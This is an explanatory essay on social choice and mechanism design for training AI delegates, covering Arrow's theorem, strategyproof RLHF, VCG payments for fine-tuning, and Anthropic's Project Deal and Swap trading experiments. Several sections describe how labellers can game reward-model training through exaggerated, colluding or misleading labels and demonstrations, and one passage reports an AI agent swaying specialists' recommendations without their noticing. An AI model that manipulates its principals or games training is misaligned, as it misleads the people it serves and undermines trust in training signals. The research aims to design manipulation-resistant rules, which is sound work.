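Majority votes can contradict one another even when every party is consistent. Suppose one party ranks three offers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three parties prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any single ranking of the offers has to overrule one of these majorities.

Kenneth Arrow proved more generally in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must rank A above B. The group's order of A and B must depend only on how the parties rank those two. No single party's ranking may always prevail.

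Pooled training fails the second condition, since adding Z to the contract terms reversed the order of X and Y. In practice, it can also fail the first. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model that scores options by their features can rank A below B even though every party prefers A. A single set of feature weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall can misorder a pair on which everyone agrees.

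Arrow's theorem covers methods that use only rankings, so one of several ways to avoid its impossibility result is to apply the utilitarian or worst-off-first rule to scores that are comparable across parties. Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains if each party's scores have their own arbitrary zero and unit. Someone must therefore decide how one party's gain compares with another's, because comparison labels do not determine this.

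A method can also work without producing a ranking. Given the cycle among A, B and C, Nash learning would choose each offer a third of the time, and no other choice would beat that on average. Some disagreements never produce cycles. If a platform's members vote on its commission rate, and each likes a rate less the further it is from their ideal, the median member's ideal rate beats or ties with every other.

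### Weighted sums and different beliefs

In 1955 John Harsanyi argued that a group's objective should be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The argument assumes that the members, and whoever chooses for them, compare risky options by expected utility and agree on the probabilities. It also assumes that the group follows any preference all its members share.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives a similar result for two players who build a machine to act for both of them. Each policy the machine could follow is a point on a graph, with one player's expected utility on each axis. The machine can choose between two policies at random, so it can reach any point on the line between them, and the reachable points form a shape without dents. At any point on the edge where neither player can gain unless the other loses, a straight line can touch the shape without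 crossing it. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the policy at that point has the highest weighted sum of the two expected utilities.

This argument does not determine the weights. Critch points out that a machine that ignores the second player also meets the condition. The economist Peter Diamond raised another objection in 1967. If two people have equal claims to something they can't share, a sum with equal weights gives the same score to handing it to the first person and to tossing a coin for it. Many people would consider the coin toss fairer.

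Critch's main result concerns players who disagree about the facts. Suppose Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 20 units of utility from half the cake, 30 from all of it and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that the tint will be green. If the robot splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the tint is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

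No fixed weights can produce the second policy. If the weights are fairly even, the robot always splits the cake. If they are uneven enough, it gives the whole cake to the same person regardless of the tint. Critch proves that if a policy cannot be improved for one player without harming the other, it must multiply each player's starting weight by the probability that player gave to what the machine has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thought a red tint 90 per cent likely while Bob thought it 10 per cent likely. Observing red makes the ratio 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and a second observation with the same probabilities would make it 81 to 1. The policy must also use each player's own beliefs to judge what would benefit that player, so an overseer who uses a single set of beliefs for both can miss agreements that both would accept.

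People already make agreements like this. A seller who trusts a van's gearbox can offer a year's warranty, which seems cheap to the seller and valuable to a doubtful buyer. But two people who both expect to win a bet can't both be right. If the tint is equally likely to be red or green, the cake bet gives Alice and Bob an average of 15 each, less than the 20 they would get by sharing. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, and an overseer with better information might reasonably refuse to count it as a gain. Critch's theorem also assumes that the players know each other's beliefs, and it does not guarantee that either player does better than they would without an agreement.

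### A rule chosen by players' votes

Voting avoids the need to measure how much each person gains. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a rule that people would vote for. Four players received coins in each of ten rounds, and one of them usually received more than the others. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among the players.

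The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to train the AI to divide the fund in ways that won the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played under the resulting rule and under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final round for money.

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
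|---|---|---|
| strict egalitarian | equally | 66.2% |
| libertarian | in proportion to the coins each player put in | 60.8% |
| liberal egalitarian | by the share of their own coins that players put in | 54.5% |
| trained on simulated selfish players | learned by the AI | 57.2% |

The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. It lost its advantage when the starting amounts were most unequal, winning 47.4 per cent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a statistical tie.

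A majority vote ignores how much each voter stands to lose, so the three poorer players might vote to take the richer player's money. The rule trained on selfish players came close to doing this. It paid mainly the poorer players, the richer player stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. The richer player had some protection because the others needed its money. The third party in the opening example has no such protection, and a two-to-one majority would approve the change that leaves it 5 worse off.

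*Deep mechanism design*, a later review by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), describes the voted rule alongside the AI Economist, a system that learned to set taxes in a simulated economy. The system's designers themselves chose its objective, the product of productivity and equality, so it is closer to training on an overseer's judgment. The simulated workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years. The review cautions that results from such simulations are only as reliable as their models of how people behave.

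### The Habermas Machine

In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, which helps groups find common ground on political questions. Participants write their opinions, and a language model drafts several group statements. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. The participants then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it. Because the reward model predicts each participant's ranking separately, its predictions show who disagrees.

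*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants, whose own opinions were at stake, preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues also asked outside judges who had taken no part in the discussion, and they too rated the machine's statements higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) summarises the other findings. Groups were less divided after the process than before it, and participants approved of the statements revised in response to their criticism more than the first ones. The first statements weighted majority and minority views by how many people held them, while the revised ones gave minority views more weight than that.

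These results probably overstate how well the method would settle a bargain. Participants give up little by endorsing a statement, whereas a seller who accepts £8,500 for a van instead of £9,500 loses £1,000. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the autonomy that deliberation should protect, and that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the machine is named, did not treat consensus as the purpose of debate.

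A more practical limit is people's time, since participants have to read, write and come back for each round. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this by having an AI representative deliberate for each person, so the group's statement depends on how accurately each representative presents that person's views.

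## Will the parties report their preferences honestly?

The methods in the previous section assume that every label is honest. But a party that knows how a platform will use its labels may gain by giving false ones. Such a party knows its own interests and misstates them on purpose, whereas the bias in the motorcycle experiments was unconscious. A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever others report. Finding such rules is part of mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested people produce a desired outcome.

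### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose two car dealers share one negotiating agent. The first cares only about speed and the second only about careful record-keeping. The platform can train the agent in a balanced style, which scores 0.5 on each, or a fast style, which scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on records. If both dealers label honestly, the balanced style scores 1 in total and the fast style 0.75, so the platform chooses the balanced one.

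The first dealer then pretends to dislike record-keeping as much as it likes speed. Its reported score for the balanced style falls to 0.5 − 0.5, or 0. The totals become 0.5 for the balanced style and 0.75 for the fast one, so the fast style wins, and the first dealer gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers to show that the method of Zhong and colleagues can be manipulated, and it shows that the worst-off-first rule can be too. If the second dealer cares equally about speed and records, the same lie makes the first dealer look like the worst-off party under the balanced style, and the rule switches to the fast one.

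A dealer can easily tell this lie through preference labels. If the first dealer were honest, it would pick each of two equally fast negotiations about half the time. To fake the dislike, it picks the one with poorer records more often. A party can also exaggerate a real preference by always choosing the same way, since more consistent choices imply a stronger preference under the Bradley-Terry formula.

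Pooling the labels does not remove the temptation to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that labellers can gain from it when pooled training follows the Borda count. When the five parties chose among contract terms X, Y and Z, Y won with an average win rate of 70 per cent, against 60 per cent for X. If one of the three parties whose favourite is X falsely ranks Z above Y, Y drops to 60 per cent and ties with X. If two do, Y drops to 50 per cent and X wins.

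A party may also be dishonest when each agent trains on its own principal's labels. In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose the second person, who prefers Stravinsky, falsely labels separate concerts as better than meeting at Bach. The delegate trained on these labels will choose Stravinsky whatever the other delegate does, so the other delegate's best reply is Stravinsky too. Meeting at Bach is no longer an equilibrium. The false label therefore secures the second person a payoff of 2 instead of a possible 1, and leaves the first with 2 instead of a possible 4.

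A single liar can do great damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a case where one labeller disagrees with all the others and claims to care intensely about something that matters to nobody. For example, suppose eleven parties are choosing between two policies. The first is worth about 1 to each of ten parties and nothing to the eleventh. The second is worth 0.01 to the eleventh and nothing to the rest, and also includes an irrelevant feature, such as a formal greeting. If the eleventh party claims to value formal greetings at slightly more than 10, the second policy wins. The total value to all parties falls from about 10 to 0.01, and the liar gains only 0.01. This is possible only if one party can claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's, so a platform that capped each party's influence would limit the damage.

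### What honesty can cost

In the worst case, no rule can remove the incentive to misreport without giving up much of the welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no labeller gains by misreporting, can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total welfare, however many labels it collects.

The proof relies on a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite established separately in the 1970s. A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by voting dishonestly. The theorem shows that a strategyproof rule with three or more possible outcomes must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. The only other strategyproof rules restrict the result to two options chosen in advance.

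Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any vote into a training problem. Each option becomes a possible behaviour, and each voter becomes a labeller who values their favourite at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must always follow one labeller or only ever choose between two options. Suppose there are k labellers and the method follows the first. If everyone else ranks that labeller's favourite last and likes that labeller's second choice best, the method achieves a total value of about 1, when the second choice would have achieved almost k. If the method only chooses between two options, both may be nearly worthless to everyone.

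Randomness does not help in the worst case. Four parties might have four different favourites but the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. Picking a party at random and giving it its favourite produces a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would produce 3.96. No party can safely report how much it likes the compromise, because if the rule took such reports into account, some party would gain by lying.

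### A median instead of a sum

Strategyproof rules can do better if the possible preferences or policies have a convenient structure. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an algorithm for the case where each party's reward is a weighted sum of known features and training can raise or lower each feature independently of the others.

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each party's labels.
2. Around each fit, mark out the range of weights that the labels leave plausible. More labels make the range narrower.
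3. For each feature, take the median of the parties' weights. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score every policy by the least favourable medians in that set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Medians resist exaggeration because an extreme report counts no more than a moderate one on the same side. If three parties give a feature weights of −1, 2 and 3, the median is 2, and it would still be 2 if the third party claimed 300. The party at −1 would like the median to be negative, but a more negative report wouldn't change it and a positive one could only raise it. In the example of the formal greetings, ten of the eleven parties give the greeting a weight of 0, so the lie doesn't move the median from 0.

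With perfect knowledge of the reported weights, honesty is always a party's best strategy. With a limited number of labels, errors in the fit can change which weight is in the middle, so a small incentive to lie remains. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from misreporting is no more than

C · κ · √[(d + ln(k/δ)) / n].

Here k is the number of parties, n the number of labels from each, d the number of features and C a constant. The factor κ measures how poorly the party's records cover the policies that could result, including the bad ones, since a liar might steer training towards any of them. Collecting four times as many labels halves the possible gain from lying.

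The result falls short of the best average welfare by at most

C · √[d ln(k/δ) / k] + C · k · κ* · √[(d + ln(k/δ)) / n],

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average and shrinks as more parties take part. The second comes from errors in the fit and grows with the number of parties. Doubling the number of parties means that each has to provide about four times as many labels to keep the second term where it was.

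The first term shrinks only if the median party resembles the average one. In the earlier example, a change gave two parties 2 units each and left a third 5 units worse off. The median is 2 and the average is −⅓, so the median rule approves a change that lowers total welfare. If a platform had 3,000 members in the same proportions, the median would still be 2. The rule protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, even when a minority really does feel more strongly.

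The assumption that features are independent is also strong, because a delegate that sells vans usually has to trade speed against price. With only one buyer and one seller, there is no middle report, so the method suits setting rules for a whole platform better than settling a single bargain. The paper gives proofs but no experiments.

### Votes and lotteries

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes strategyproof rules in terms of menus. The other parties' reports determine a party's menu, the set of outcomes it can bring about, and the rule selects the outcome on that menu that the party's own report ranks highest. Since the party cannot change its menu, it has no reason to lie about its preferences.

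One rule of this kind holds a separate vote on each decision the trained model will face. Another picks a party at random for each decision and follows that party's preference. The researchers prove that, when preferences are weighted sums of known features, a single trained model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery exactly or as closely as a developer wants.

Both rules count which side a party is on and ignore how much it cares. If 99 of 100 parties mildly favour something that would ruin the other one, a lottery will usually choose it. If that party's stakes can grow without limit, so can the loss. The study's four real datasets covered kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems (choices about whom to sacrifice in an accident) and answers from language models. In all four, the lottery lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare, because no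 small group had strong preferences opposed to weak ones among nearly everyone else. The researchers fitted the preferences to people's existing choices, so the test measured how much welfare a strategyproof rule loses, not whether people would exploit a rule that isn't strategyproof.

The same paper shows that ordinary pooled training can itself be strategyproof if every party always picks the option it prefers, the training questions match those the model will face later, and the model then chooses between options at random, in proportion to the labels. A party that already picks its favourite every time cannot exaggerate further. The result does not cover a platform that trains its delegates to produce only the highest-scoring behaviour, as in the example with X, Y and Z. It also fails for parties whose honest answers would vary, since they can gain by pretending to be certain.

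### Charging for influence

Another approach lets parties state how much they care but charges them for the effect of what they say. The best-known version, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, and each party pays the amount by which its presence lowers the total for everyone else.

Suppose a platform must choose between two bargaining policies.

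| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| policy A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| policy B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

If everyone reports honestly, policy A wins. Without party 1, policy B would win, and parties 2 and 3 would get a total of 5 instead of 0. Party 1 therefore pays 5, which leaves it a net gain of 1. Parties 2 and 3 pay nothing, because policy A would still win if either one were absent.

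Given the others' reports, party 1 is in effect choosing between policy B for free and policy A for 5. It can do no better than report its true value, which gets it the better of the two. If policy A were worth only 4 to it, claiming 6 would win policy A at a loss of 1. Party 2 cannot gain by lying either if the others' reports stay the same. To make policy B win, it would have to claim more than 4. It would then pay 4, because the others would have had 6 without it and party 3 gets only 2 from policy B, but policy B is worth only 3 to party 2.

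Parties 2 and 3 can manipulate the mechanism by colluding. If each claims that policy B is worth 7, policy B wins by 14 to 6. Without party 2, party 3's claim of 7 would still have beaten party 1's 6, so party 2 did not change the outcome and pays nothing. The same is true of party 3. They get policy B for free, party 1 gets nothing, and the true total value falls from 6 to 5. Neither would gain by backing out, since the other's claim would still make policy B win at no charge. One party with two accounts could do the same thing alone, so a platform would have to verify who its members are as well as watch for deals between them.

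The payment must also go to someone other than parties 2 and 3. If they received the 5 as compensation, they could raise it by overstating what they lost.

### Payments for fine-tuning a shared model

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to groups that share one language model, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider then trains the model to maximise the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

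Without payments, almost any group can gain by lying. If it has some use for every answer but likes some more than others, it can report a lower value for the one it likes least, and training will produce that answer less often. Sun and colleagues therefore charge group i

p_i = W₋ᵢ(model trained without i) − W₋ᵢ(model trained with i),

where W₋ᵢ is the total value to all the other groups, less the penalty. Under this rule, honest reporting is every group's best strategy, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. If the reward models contain errors of up to ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its reward model.

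The main burden is extra training. To find each group's charge, the provider has to train another model without that group, so ten groups need ten extra training runs. One method that needs less computing compares the final model with versions saved during its own training, but it doesn't strictly guarantee honesty. Another uses short extra runs, which preserve the incentive to be honest but can leave the provider owing money to a group. The charging rule also works only for objectives that add up the groups' values, not for the Nash or worst-off-first rules.

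Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Meta's Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups, one that valued harmless answers and one that valued humour. In a second test, one group valued the quality of summaries and the other valued their faithfulness. The researchers scripted two kinds of lie: a group either overstated its size or subtracted part of the other group's scores from its own. Both lies got the group a model it liked better, but the payments rose enough to make honesty the best choice in every case. To reduce the amount of training, the researchers chose among ready-made mixtures of models. The results confirm that the arithmetic works with real reward models, but people looking for loopholes might find lies that the researchers did not script.

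In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask labellers for probabilities instead of picks. In their example, one labeller favours the first of two answers by 60 to 40, and the others all favour the second by 80 to 20. The combining rule takes the lowest number anyone gave each answer and rescales the pair to add up to 100. If everyone reports honestly, the lowest numbers are 20 and 40, and the result is 33 to 67. If the first labeller instead reports about 87 to 13, the lowest numbers become 20 and 13, and the result is 60 to 40, which is that labeller's true preference.

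Their remedy is to charge each labeller for how far that labeller's report moves the combined answer away from the other labellers' opinions. They prove that honesty is then always best, if labellers care only about the charge and how close the combined answer is to their own opinion. They did not test the payments in their experiments.

A third design, the token auction that *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes, sells influence directly. Each party submits a bid along with its own language model's proposed probabilities for the next word or part of a word, and the auction mixes the proposals according to the bids. Honest bidding is possible as long as a higher bid never moves the mixture away from the bidder's own proposal. However, Sun and colleagues point out that the auction does not deal with parties who misreport their preferences.

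Companies normally pay labellers, so a scheme that charged labellers might leave a company with few labels. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or that an AI company could vary what it pays each labeller. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives impractical in many real applications. A platform that already charges its members could add such a fee more easily, but payments measure willingness to pay, so a rich dealer can outbid a poor one who has more at stake.

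### When lying has a price of its own

Payments are unnecessary if lying already harms the liar. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people without knowing what they want. Each person first demonstrates a preference by doing the task, and the robot tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. If the demonstrations matter little to the people giving them, Gibbard's results apply and nearly every useful rule is open to manipulation.

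Suppose a robot copies the average of two people's demonstrations, and the second person wants it to spend 12 of its 40 steps in a certain area. If the first person's demonstration never goes there, an honest demonstration by the second gives an average of only 6 steps, so the second person has to demonstrate 24 to get 12. In a small simulated grid, a misleading demonstration helped the person giving it when the two people wanted different things, but honesty was best when their wishes overlapped.

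In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a computer can find such misleading demonstrations quickly, so we can't assume they are too hard to find. They cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations. Pranksters got it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours, partly by sending it extreme messages, and faced no serious consequences for sending them.

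A party gains from voting dishonestly less often if it must live through the option it votes for. Suppose a party values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two voters have chosen its second and third options. An honest vote creates a three-way tie, which a random draw settles, so the party gets ⅓ on average. Voting for its second choice makes that option win, which gives the party 0.4. But if the party must also live through the option it votes for, an honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33, or 0.83, and a vote for its second choice is worth 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.8. Across all possible preferences in this small election, this requirement reduces the share open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

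On this reasoning, a platform should learn more from a seller who accepts or refuses real offers than from one who labels old records. Real offers protect less against dishonest reports when the trained delegate will act far more often than the seller does. A dealer who refuses a few good offers while the platform is watching might gain from delegates that bargain harder in thousands of later sales.

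Even when people choose honestly, their choices reveal only their favourite and not how good the alternatives are. The first paper suggests that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen it before. This gives people a reason to reveal their second and third preferences too.

### The limit on a bargain between two parties

The problem is particularly hard to solve with one buyer and one seller. Suppose the van's buyer would pay at most £10,000, the seller would accept no less than £8,000, and each knows only their own limit. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule would charge the buyer the seller's minimum, £8,000, and pay the seller the buyer's maximum, £10,000. Neither party's report affects their own price, so both can safely be honest. But someone has to supply the £2,000 difference, which is the entire gain from the sale.

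Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure avoids this conflict when each side knows its own limit but only a range of possible limits for the other, and the ranges overlap so that a sale may or may not be worthwhile. Under these conditions, no procedure can do all of the following: complete every worthwhile sale, make honesty each side's best choice when the other is honest, ensure that neither side expects to lose by taking part, and run without outside money. Entry fees could cover the £2,000, but a seller with a high minimum would expect to gain little from bargaining and would stay away.

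The loss can be moderate. If both limits are equally likely to be anywhere between £6,000 and £10,000, the best procedure without a subsidy completes a sale only when the buyer's limit is at least £1,000 above the seller's. It achieves about 84 per cent of the possible gains. This van would sell, but a van worth £9,000 to the buyer and £8,500 to the seller would not.

The theorem covers any mixture of labelling, training and bargaining in which information about the limits comes only from the two parties, so better training cannot remove the seller's reason to overstate its minimum. An overseer can avoid the problem only by adding something from outside, such as a subsidy or independent evidence of what the van is worth to each side. There is also no conflict if everyone knows that the buyer would pay at least £9,000 and the seller would accept £9,000, because both would always agree to that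 fixed price.

### Labels that are simply wrong

A platform could instead ignore motives and prepare for some labels to be false. Nika and colleagues take this approach for several agents with separate rewards. They assume an attacker who can read the whole dataset and then change any part of some records, including the negotiations and the labels. Their method estimates each party's rewards with a procedure designed to withstand such changes, and allows for any remaining error.

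Collecting more records shrinks one part of the error bound, but not the part caused by corruption, which depends on the fraction of records corrupted. The guarantee also requires that the attacker corrupt less than half of the records. Each record carries a label from every party, so a seller who lies in most of its labels corrupts most of the records by itself. The guarantee is therefore useful against scattered errors or an intruder with limited access, but much less useful against a principal who controls every label from its side.

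### Does the overseer have reasons to be honest?

An overseer with no stake in the outcome has no incentive to favour either side, but also none to label carefully. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent labellers in two preference datasets. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so collecting more labels from the same people would not cancel it out.

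Carelessness can also go unnoticed. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which labellers failed to notice that someone had swapped their stated preferences. AI judges relied on superficial cues, so they did not solve the problem. Reward models trained on the unstable labels showed no visible change on the standard tests. A party with £1,000 at stake would have more reason to notice if a platform recorded the opposite of its stated preference, so letting the parties inspect the overseer's labels could catch some of these errors.

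Bribery is a more concentrated danger than exaggeration by a party, because an overseer's labels shape the delegates on both sides. Suppose delegates trained on those labels handle 1,000 van sales, and a slight preference for tough sellers in the labels would raise the average price by £100. Sellers as a group could pay the overseer up to £100,000 without losing money, while an honest overseer would gain nothing comparable by refusing.

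Several overseers are harder to corrupt than one, if the platform uses their median. Suppose five of them put the fair price of a van at £8,700, £8,900, £9,000, £9,100 and £9,300. If a seller bribes the middle one to say £20,000, the median rises only to £9,100, while the average rises from £9,000 to £11,200. Three bribed overseers could still move the median as far as they liked.

A side that can choose the overseer does not need to bribe anyone. For example, a seller who picks from the same five overseers can appoint the one who considers £9,300 fair, without anyone lying. Overseers who want to be hired again may also learn which opinions the client prefers.

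One partial solution, used in labour arbitration, is for the two sides to take turns striking names from a list. The seller would first remove the overseer who favours £8,700, and the buyer would remove the one who favours £9,300. They would then remove those at £8,900 and £9,100, leaving the one at £9,000. This works only if the list is balanced, and a trading platform that earns a commission on the sale price has a reason to fill it with overseers who favour high prices.

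## How well do AI delegates represent their principals?

Even an honest party can only label what it notices. If a delegate sells the van for £8,500 when a better delegate would have got £9,200, the seller sees a price above the £8,000 minimum and may be content. If the seller can't tell the two delegates apart, training on the seller's labels won't improve how either of them bargains.

### A market run by delegates

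Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested delegates with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their delegate should negotiate. The answers shaped the delegate's instructions. Each delegate had $100 to spend, and once trading began, nobody could intervene or approve a deal.

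The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every delegate was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one run, an all-Opus one, counted. Its delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to exchange the goods. Participants learned how the runs differed only after answering a survey.

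Many items sold in more than one run, so their prices could be compared. On average, the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller's delegate instead of Haiku, and for $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer's. The median price was only $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Each person made roughly three sales and three purchases per run, so the average differences add up to about $15 per person in each run.

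People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals. The researchers warn that the price figures may overstate the model's effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, although finding them is also part of a delegate's job.

### What the participants noticed

In the survey, people rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant balanced and scores towards either end meant that the deal favoured one side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

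Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one of the mixed runs and Opus in the other. After seeing the results of all four runs, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce. If 61 per cent of all such people preferred their Opus run, as in this group, a study would need about 84 people for that split to be statistically significant by the usual test.

Not everyone who preferred a Haiku run was mistaken. The runs produced different purchases, and a person might sensibly prefer getting a better book to saving $5. The fairness question is also a weak test of how well a delegate represents its principal, because a delegate can win a few extra dollars without making a deal unfair.

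Still, a reward model fitted to the fairness ratings would have had no basis for scoring Opus's bargaining above Haiku's. This is partly because participants rated each deal by itself. A seller who sees only the $38 sale of the bike doesn't know that $65 was possible, but would choose the $65 sale if shown both. A developer who wants party labels to reward good bargaining should therefore ask principals to compare two negotiations over the same item.

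People can also overlook how much an agent has influenced their judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied 50 specialists who analysed data with an AI agent and then made a policy recommendation. At several points, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists followed the agent on 86 per cent of the analytical decisions. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. A delegate that reports to its principal has similar chances to shape what the principal thinks of a deal, although the task in this study was not a negotiation.

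### Finding out what the principal wants

A delegate can bargain well for the wrong thing. One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned. The delegate had judged the person's tastes accurately but had not learned enough in the interview to avoid a duplicate.

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured this problem. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent a delegate to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so that the researchers could check how well each delegate understood its principal. The delegates put 61 per cent of the pairs of books in the same order as their principals did, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

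Anthropic considers that surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but a delegate relying on its own ranking would still get about four comparisons in ten wrong, however well it traded. The researchers found that the delegates did trade well, and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their principals.

The two experiments suggest different uses for the parties' judgments. Participants in Project Deal were poor at noticing that a weaker model had cost them money, though anyone could have seen this from the prices. In Project Swap, the delegates didn't know their principals' tastes, and a participant's ranking of ten books supplied 45 preference labels about them. An overseer could not have provided those labels, even after reading every message on the trading floor.

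Principals may also misjudge how much to delegate. Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred an AI adviser, which leaves the decision to them, but did better with a delegate. A platform that asked its users to choose between the two would therefore pick the adviser. That choice isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may value making their own decisions, which a measure of their gains would leave out.

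### Do instructions matter?

Some participants in Project Deal asked for a friendly delegate and others for a tough one, and one told theirs to start with very low offers. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold, what they sold for, or what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews accounted for almost all of the difference. The delegates could follow instructions about style. When one participant asked for a cowboy down on his luck, the delegate stayed in character throughout. In Project Swap, too, the model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did.

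Instructions mattered more in other research. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model the same and varied the people who wrote its prompts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that the delegates' outcomes in that study reflected and amplified the differences between their principals. Anthropic acknowledges that its own finding is in some tension with this. One possible explanation is that Claude interviewed everyone in Project Deal the same way, which may have evened out differences in how well people write prompts.

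If principals differ in how well they instruct a delegate, they probably also differ in how well they label its training data. Training each delegate on its own principal's labels could then give the best delegates to people who are already good at explaining what they want.

### Delegates against a theoretical benchmark

Prices from a single market show that one delegate did better than another, but not how well either could have done. Liang and Xu used a bargaining game for which theorists have worked out how fully rational players would behave. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The buyer and seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds.

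The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best one given its beliefs about the other. Players use the rules of probability to update those beliefs from the offers they see. A seller who receives a very small order may conclude that demand is probably low. The profit from each contract is calculated from the numbers in it, so no human or AI judge is involved.

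Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When models bargained against copies of themselves, they reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and achieved 95.4 per cent of the possible combined profit. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. If each round of delay cuts a deal's value by 10 per cent for both sides, a deal in the third round is worth 81 per cent of the same deal in the first. Overall, delay and poor contracts together lost about a third of the possible value. The researchers treat this as a stress test, since a round between language models takes seconds and may cost a real company almost nothing.

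Weaker models were also unreliable. The researchers told all the agents to reject any contract that would lose them money, but the weakest tier of models agreed in 19.2 per cent of cases to a contract that would lose one side money. The figure was 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and zero for the strongest. A simple program that calculates the profit before a delegate signs could prevent these losses.

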